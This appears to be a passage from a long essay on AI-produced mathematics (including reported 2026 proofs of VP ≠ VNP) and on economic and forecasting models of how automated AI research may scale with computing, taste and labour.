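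Antihydra and R(5,5) show that natural questions can be hard. Both take only a few sentences to state. Nobody designed either to be difficult, although busy beaver researchers found Antihydra by removing every machine they could solve.

Theorems about very large inputs can also mislead in the other direction. OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis gives a method for SAT problems that beats exhaustive search on large enough inputs. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with the best bound tries every case unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The method also doesn't help with every problem in NP. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into SAT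 adds too many variables.

A proof that P and NP differ would have a similar limitation. Fortnow points out that SAT solvers and neural networks could still work well on the problems people care about.

### The proof that VP and VNP differ

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a Lean-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture by Leslie Valiant that complexity theorists had regarded since the late 1970s as a warm-up to P versus NP. OpenAI released its own proof less than four hours later. The conjecture is about two formulas for a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables too, the permanent is the determinant with every minus sign changed to a plus.

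For a 20-by-20 table, the formulas for the determinant and the permanent each have about 2.4 × 10^18 terms. The minus signs in the determinant make it possible to simplify the table step by step and compute the determinant with a few thousand multiplications. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for the permanent. The class VP contains the formulas that can be computed with a number of additions and multiplications bounded by a fixed power of the number of variables. The class VNP contains both VP and the permanent.

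Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that Anthropic's proof puts the permanent outside VP by showing that computing it for an n × n table takes at least about 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations, for some positive constant c. This bound eventually exceeds every fixed power of n, but slowly. If c is 1 and the logarithm is base 2, it exceeds n³ only when n is more than 134 million. The best known methods take roughly 2^n operations, so the true number needed could be far higher than the bound.

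The result does not settle P versus NP, because a method restricted to adding and multiplying may be much weaker than an ordinary program. Fortnow illustrates the difference with the problem of testing whether a small circuit of additions and multiplications always gives zero. If a nonzero output is possible, random inputs will very likely produce one. The corresponding question about true-or-false formulas is SAT, for which no known method is always fast.

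Experts disagree about how close a proof that P ≠ NP is. Fortnow doesn't expect to see one in his lifetime, from people or machines. Varun Kanade, an Oxford researcher cited in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), thinks the problem still needs new methods. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson raised his confidence that P ≠ NP only from 95% to 96%. A day later he wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof was not far off.

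The proof matters more for Dean and Naibo's claim about what AI can do. It rules out infinitely many shortcuts for the permanent, so a search for a witness could not have produced it. Nor could such a search have produced a result on multiplying tables that OpenAI released the next day. AlphaEvolve's method with 48 multiplications, applied repeatedly to blocks, multiplies n-by-n tables in about n^2.79 steps, compared with n^2.81 for Strassen's. According to Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, OpenAI proved that the best possible exponent is exactly 2.25. A search for better methods could have lowered the exponent, but it could not have proved that no lower one is possible.

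### "The Bitter Lesson" and the value of learning

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, was more optimistic about search in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that AI researchers had repeatedly built human knowledge into their programs, and that general methods had overtaken these programs as computing became cheaper. He named search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computing. His examples included chess, Go and speech recognition.

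Learning helps a search by lowering its effective branching factor. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so there are roughly 2.8 × 10^15 sequences of ten moves. If a trained network can narrow each choice to three moves, 59,049 sequences remain. However, the network may discard the best move, so the search is guided rather than exhaustive.

The same arithmetic applies to text. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens could write 10^5,000 different texts of 1,000 tokens. Suppose training leaves it as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among three equally likely ones, so that it is effectively choosing among about 10^477 texts. Reducing the three to 2.9 would make this number about 500 trillion times smaller. The real gain is smaller because many different texts express the same proof, but this may help explain why a slightly better model can solve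 problems its predecessor failed every time.

Board games let researchers measure how far learning can replace search. In 2018 DeepMind's AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions a second, while the conventional program Stockfish examined about 60 million. In 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155 and lost six. Andy Jones measured the trade-off more directly in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), using Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. A program trained with ten times as much computing could play equally well using about a fifteenth as much during the game. This reduction stops when the program examines only one position per move.

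Training is done once, before play, while search has to be repeated for every move, so heavy training is worthwhile if a program will play many games. But in Go, at least, a trained program still played much better with search. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, a gap at which the weaker player would almost never win.

Sutton's lesson fits much of the record in mathematics. On the OEIS conjectures, for example, newer models in a simple loop did far better than the more elaborate AlphaProof Nexus. But the newer models still relied on human knowledge, which they had learned from mathematicians' writing. For Navier–Stokes, that writing probably included the method they needed.

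Learning can replace only part of the search in an impossibility proof. In an exhaustive search for a 43-point Ramsey graph, a trained model could choose better places to split the cases, but it could not skip a case just because it looked unpromising.

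## What the record implies for forecasts of automated research

Forecasting automated research requires estimating the rate of discovery from a growing supply of computing power. More computing power allows more attempts, so a forecast depends on how much the results improve as the number of attempts grows. Economists studied this question long before language models existed.

### Weitzman's model of combined ideas

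In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman treats an invention as a combination of two existing ideas. Thomas Edison, for example, tried thousands of filament materials in his light bulb before he found one that worked. Each successful combination can become part of another, as light bulbs did in desk lamps and headlights.

*Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an article on such models, gives the example of 100 ideas, which form 4,950 pairs. If researchers test every pair and 1% work, they have 49 new ideas, rounding down, which form new pairs with each other and with the old ones.

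| Rounds completed | Ideas | New pairs to test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4,950 |
| 1 | 149 | 6,076 |
| 2 | 209 | 10,710 |
| 5 | 1,871 | 1.6 million |
| 6 | 17,591 | 153 million |

If each test cost $1 million, the entire US GDP of 2020, about $21 trillion, would have paid for 21 million tests. That is more than enough to test every pair of ideas after five rounds, but only a seventh of the pairs after six. From then on, the testing budget limits progress, and additional ideas do not speed it up. Laboratories already face this limit with the 381,000 crystals GNoME predicted.

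Weitzman's model gives steady growth only if the same share of pairs keeps working. If good combinations become rarer, growth can stop.

### Jones's formula for the best of many attempts

Jones (2021), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, lets ideas vary in quality and assumes that people use only the best one found so far. Let K be the number of ideas tried, Z the quality of the best, and F̄(x) the chance that a new idea is better than x. Jones shows that as K grows, K × F̄(Z) settles into a stable random pattern with an average of 1. After a million tries, then, the next try has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of beating the best. To estimate the best result, one solves

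F̄(Z) = 1/K

Suppose one idea in ten scores above 1, one in a hundred above 2, one in a thousand above 3, and so on. The best of 1,000 ideas will then score about 3 and the best of a million about 6. Other assumptions about how quickly good ideas thin out give very different results:

| How good ideas thin out | Best of 1,000 | Best of 1 million | Best of 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 3.1 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
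| Ten times rarer with each extra point | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Eight times rarer with each doubling of quality | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

In the middle row, doubling the number of tries every year raises the best result by only 0.3 points a year. Because this gain stays the same as the best result rises, the percentage growth shrinks towards zero.

Jones gets steady percentage growth in the best score by letting the number of recipes tried grow even faster. If a recipe can include or leave out each of N ingredients, there are 2^N recipes. Ten ingredients give 1,024 recipes, and the best one scores about 3. Twenty give about a million recipes and a best score of 6, and forty give about a trillion and a best score of 12. The best score doubles whenever the number of ingredients doubles, so if the number of ingredients grows by 2% a year, the best score does too.

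Nobody can test a trillion recipes one by one. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* points out that the researchers in Jones's model in effect sort through the combinations for free and spend money only on the promising ones. If every test cost something, growth would slow. The article also describes a model by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, who doubt that AI could keep sorting the combinations forever. 266 ideas can be combined in about 10^80 ways, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

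A large number of candidates doesn't by itself make an exhaustive search hopeless, because a search can rule out many at once. The search that settled Keller's conjecture ruled out about 10^427 sets in large blocks. Whether AI can sort a large set of ideas depends on whether the ideas have a structure that lets it do the same.

Jones's formula can also be used to compare improving the ideas with trying more of them. On the bell curve, the best of a million tries scores about 4.75. Raising the average quality of the ideas by one point would raise that score to 5.75. Reaching 5.75 without the improvement would take about 230 million tries, or 230 times as many. For a search of 1,000 tries, matching the same improvement would take about 46 times as many. So the longer a search has run, the more attempts a given improvement in the ideas can replace.

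### Research taste in forecasts of AI progress

Early forecasts of human-level AI relied mostly on computing power. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Hans Moravec compared computers with the brain in 1988 and predicted human-level AI in 2010, then moved the date to 2040 in 1999. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train something like a brain, and counted better algorithms as extra computing. If a company triples its computing and a new algorithm halves the amount needed, its "effective compute" grows sixfold. Cotra's median date was 2050.

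Newer forecasts also try to model where the better algorithms come from. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, separates running experiments from choosing them. Its model gives AI a level of research taste, meaning skill at setting directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The number of experiments depends on how much coding people and AI systems can do and on how much computing is available for experiments. In simplified form:

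growth rate of software efficiency = taste × experiments ÷ S^β

Here S is how efficient the software already is, and β measures how quickly further improvements become harder to find. If β is 1 and taste stays fixed, doubling the number of experiments once doubles the growth rate of S at first, but the rate falls back to its old level by the time S has doubled. Growth stays high only if the number of experiments keeps multiplying, much as in Jones's model.

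If taste improves along with the AI, growth can speed up without any more experiments. Each time S doubles, growth becomes 1.5 times as fast if the AI's taste triples, but slows to 75% of its earlier rate if taste rises by only 50%. The AI Futures Project calls the accelerating case a "taste-only singularity" and expects better coding to matter less and less as computing power for experiments runs short.

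Other forecasts don't treat research taste separately. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, combines taste with software engineering in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), a better AI model supplies more "quality-adjusted" labour, which adds to research effort and so produces a better model. Because labour is adjusted for quality, many mediocre AI researchers can count the same as a few excellent ones in this forecast.

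| Model | Quality of the choices | If only the number of attempts grows |
|---|---|---|
| Weitzman | A fixed share of ideas works | Progress follows spending on tests |
| Jones | Fixed odds of a good idea | Steady growth needs an explosion of attempts |
| AI Futures Project | A separate variable, taste | Gains shrink as computing for experiments runs short |
| METR's simpler model | Combined with engineering skill | No separate prediction |
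| Davidson | Combined with the amount of labour | Progress speeds up until computing limits it |

The record in mathematics supports treating taste separately from the number of attempts, since extra attempts didn't help GPT-6 Astra with most of the chosen Erdős conjectures. A forecasting model that counts quality and quantity as one kind of labour could fail to account for this.

These forecasts also depend heavily on guesses. The AI Futures Model has a setting for whether the length of tasks AI can complete grows faster than exponentially, and METR notes that changing it could move the predicted date for the full automation of coding from 2028 to 2049.

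### The dispute over computing for experiments

An AI company could run a million copies of a good researcher, but they would have to share its chips. A simple formula shows what is at stake:

research effort = 1 ÷ (a/C + (1 − a)/L)

C is computing for experiments and L is research labour, both measured relative to today. The number a is between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly computing limits research now. If computing stays the same, C is 1, and extra labour has these effects:

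| How much computing limits research | Twice the labour | Ten times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly (a = 0.8) | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| Moderately (a = 0.2) | 1.67 | 3.57 | 5 |
| Not at all (a = 0) | 2 | 10 | no limit |

Past data don't settle which row is closest to the truth. In 2025 the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu fitted two versions of a more general formula to data from four AI companies. One version implied that labour can easily replace computing. The other, which accounted for the need for experiments to grow along with the largest models, implied that labour can hardly replace computing.

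The newest evidence comes from METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026, reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-defined tasks, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) converts this into a speed-up factor of about 1.7 from AI alone.

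Davidson, who had expected less, thinks this counts against the view that extra labour barely helps without extra computing. In the table, even unlimited labour could not achieve a speed-up of 1.7 if a were 0.8. But that speed-up fits the middle row, where labour has roughly doubled and progress could never exceed five times today's pace. Davidson finds a limit of several times today's pace more plausible than the stronger view, and the new evidence doesn't test it. Some new algorithms may also work only at larger scales. Finding them would then require larger training runs, no matter how many researchers there were.

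The AI Futures Project, however, argues that a company with vast amounts of AI labour could turn to research that needs fewer experiments. METR also saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident.

But the 1.7 figure is far from certain. METR's estimate of the total acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and was 1.4 when it included models from other companies. A speed-up of 1.1 would fit even the top row. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

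A new training method could also explain Anthropic's acceleration. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on the forum LessWrong, nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's acceleration shouldn't be the same one-off gain arriving later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models, which makes this plausible. If the new training method caused the acceleration, the episode is weak evidence of how far extra AI labour can replace computing.

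Forecasters have nevertheless brought their dates forward quickly. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report that Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months, partly because AI had learned to complete longer programming tasks sooner than expected. By November, Lifland and colleagues all thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, which is the point at issue in the dispute over taste and computing.

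### What OpenAI's pretraining record measures

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Its loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of this loss on a fixed set of its own code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the figures: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

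In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from the size of the training run, would have suggested a slowdown.

A model with lower loss produces unlikely text in fewer of its attempts. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 multiplies the average probability per token of the correct text by e^0.15, or about 1.16. Over 1,000 tokens, this compounds to a factor of e^150, or about 10^65. In the terms used for earlier cases, the better model has the same effect as a large insight.

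We can use the same arithmetic to compare extra attempts with improvements in the model. A million attempts multiply the chance of producing one particular text by at most a million, or e^13.8. For a text of 1,000 tokens, lowering the loss by 0.0138 per token has the same effect, and OpenAI's models improved by that much in about a month at their 2026 pace. This comparison is very rough because the loss is an average over easy and hard tokens in computer code, while a proof may depend on a few hard steps.

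We can't tell from the record where the improvement came from. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research and used computing power it already had. That would explain a sudden drop without any research done by AI. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being released almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in between must have come mostly from later stages of training. The article also reports Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact, but considers this unlikely.

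Combined benchmark scores don't show the same break. One possible reason, according to a METR note from 5 December described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Loss measures the quality of a single prediction. A benchmark score also depends on how well a model tries ideas, detects mistakes and starts again, which is closer to search. A model can therefore improve a lot on one measure and much less on the other.

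On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that improvements in algorithms have been the main source of growth in what models can do (Kaplan, 2026). Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than outside estimates had typically assumed.

This is good evidence that larger training runs were not the main cause, but it doesn't show that people or AI systems reasoned their way to the better algorithms. They may have found many of these algorithms by testing thousands of changes, as Karpathy's agent did on a small scale. Algorithms that save computing in training may have taken a great deal of computing to discover, and Kaplan himself calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

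Pachocki thinks pretraining could conceivably see an avalanche of advances as soon as 2027, like the one in mathematics. Unlike most theorems, pretraining gives a search a numerical score to improve, and an AI system can collect thousands of these scores from small models with little compute. But testing a change in the largest models takes far more compute than checking a proof in Lean, so choosing the right changes to test matters more in pretraining.

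### How forecasts about AI mathematics have turned out

Forecasts based on computing power alone have worked well for one type of mathematical problem. In an interview with Epoch AI, the mathematician Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto says colleagues in computational number theory use Moore's law to predict, with reasonable accuracy, the year a problem will be solved. One such problem is finding three cubes, positive or negative, that add up to a given number. People know the method and roughly how much computing each case needs. If a case costs 100 times too much and computing per dollar grows by 49% a year, it becomes affordable in about 12 years, unless someone finds a better method first.

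Litt's forecasts concerned research for which nobody has such a method. In March 2025 he bet Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, that by 2030 AI would not autonomously produce papers as good as the best few of 2025 at a cost comparable to human experts'. Litt offered three-to-one odds, which implies he gave AI at most a 25% chance. In February 2026 he wrote that he expected to lose.

Events since then suggest that the original estimate was much too low. OpenAI's October results, which include a proof of the unique games conjecture, needed little human guidance. Even if each of the roughly 3,600 failures took as much computing as an average success, the total would be only about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro per result. But the bet is about papers, and the unique games paper is very hard to read, so Litt could still dispute whether it qualifies.

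In the interview, recorded some months after the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Litt expected AI to resolve mildly interesting conjectures within a year. He thought the models of the time could already solve some of them with "pass at 1 million", meaning at least one success in a million attempts. He was right about the first but greatly underestimated the progress, since by mid-2026 Claude Opus 4.8 was solving 30% of the OEIS conjectures.

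Litt also rated the models as weak in algebraic geometry and number theory, where writing code often doesn't help. Yet the Jacobian conjecture belongs to algebraic geometry, and Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis draws on large parts of both fields. Litt did allow for this kind of change. He thought the main obstacle was that models couldn't carry out tasks that take a person six months, and said he wouldn't be surprised to see high-quality mathematics once they could. He was less sure whether this was the only obstacle.

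Litt expected a lot from search, including automated hunts for unusual examples, and thought that searching through a million things could be far more valuable than searching through a hundred. But he imagined that a model with more computing would be "just trying more and more things" without its ideas getting better. His main error was to underrate how quickly the models' ideas would improve. If the number of attempts had been the main obstacle, older models with large budgets should have achieved similar results. Instead, Claude Opus 4.8 beat AlphaProof Nexus's elaborate search on the OEIS conjectures with only a simple loop.

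Dean and Naibo made a similar error in 2024, when they expected automated methods to remain forms of brute force.

The Navier–Stokes problem offers the best argument that forecasters underrated search, because OpenAI ran an enormous number of attempts to complete a method that people had already published. But Buckmaster and Alpöge had reached the related Euler result without a large number of agents, so OpenAI may not have needed all 10,000 of its agents.
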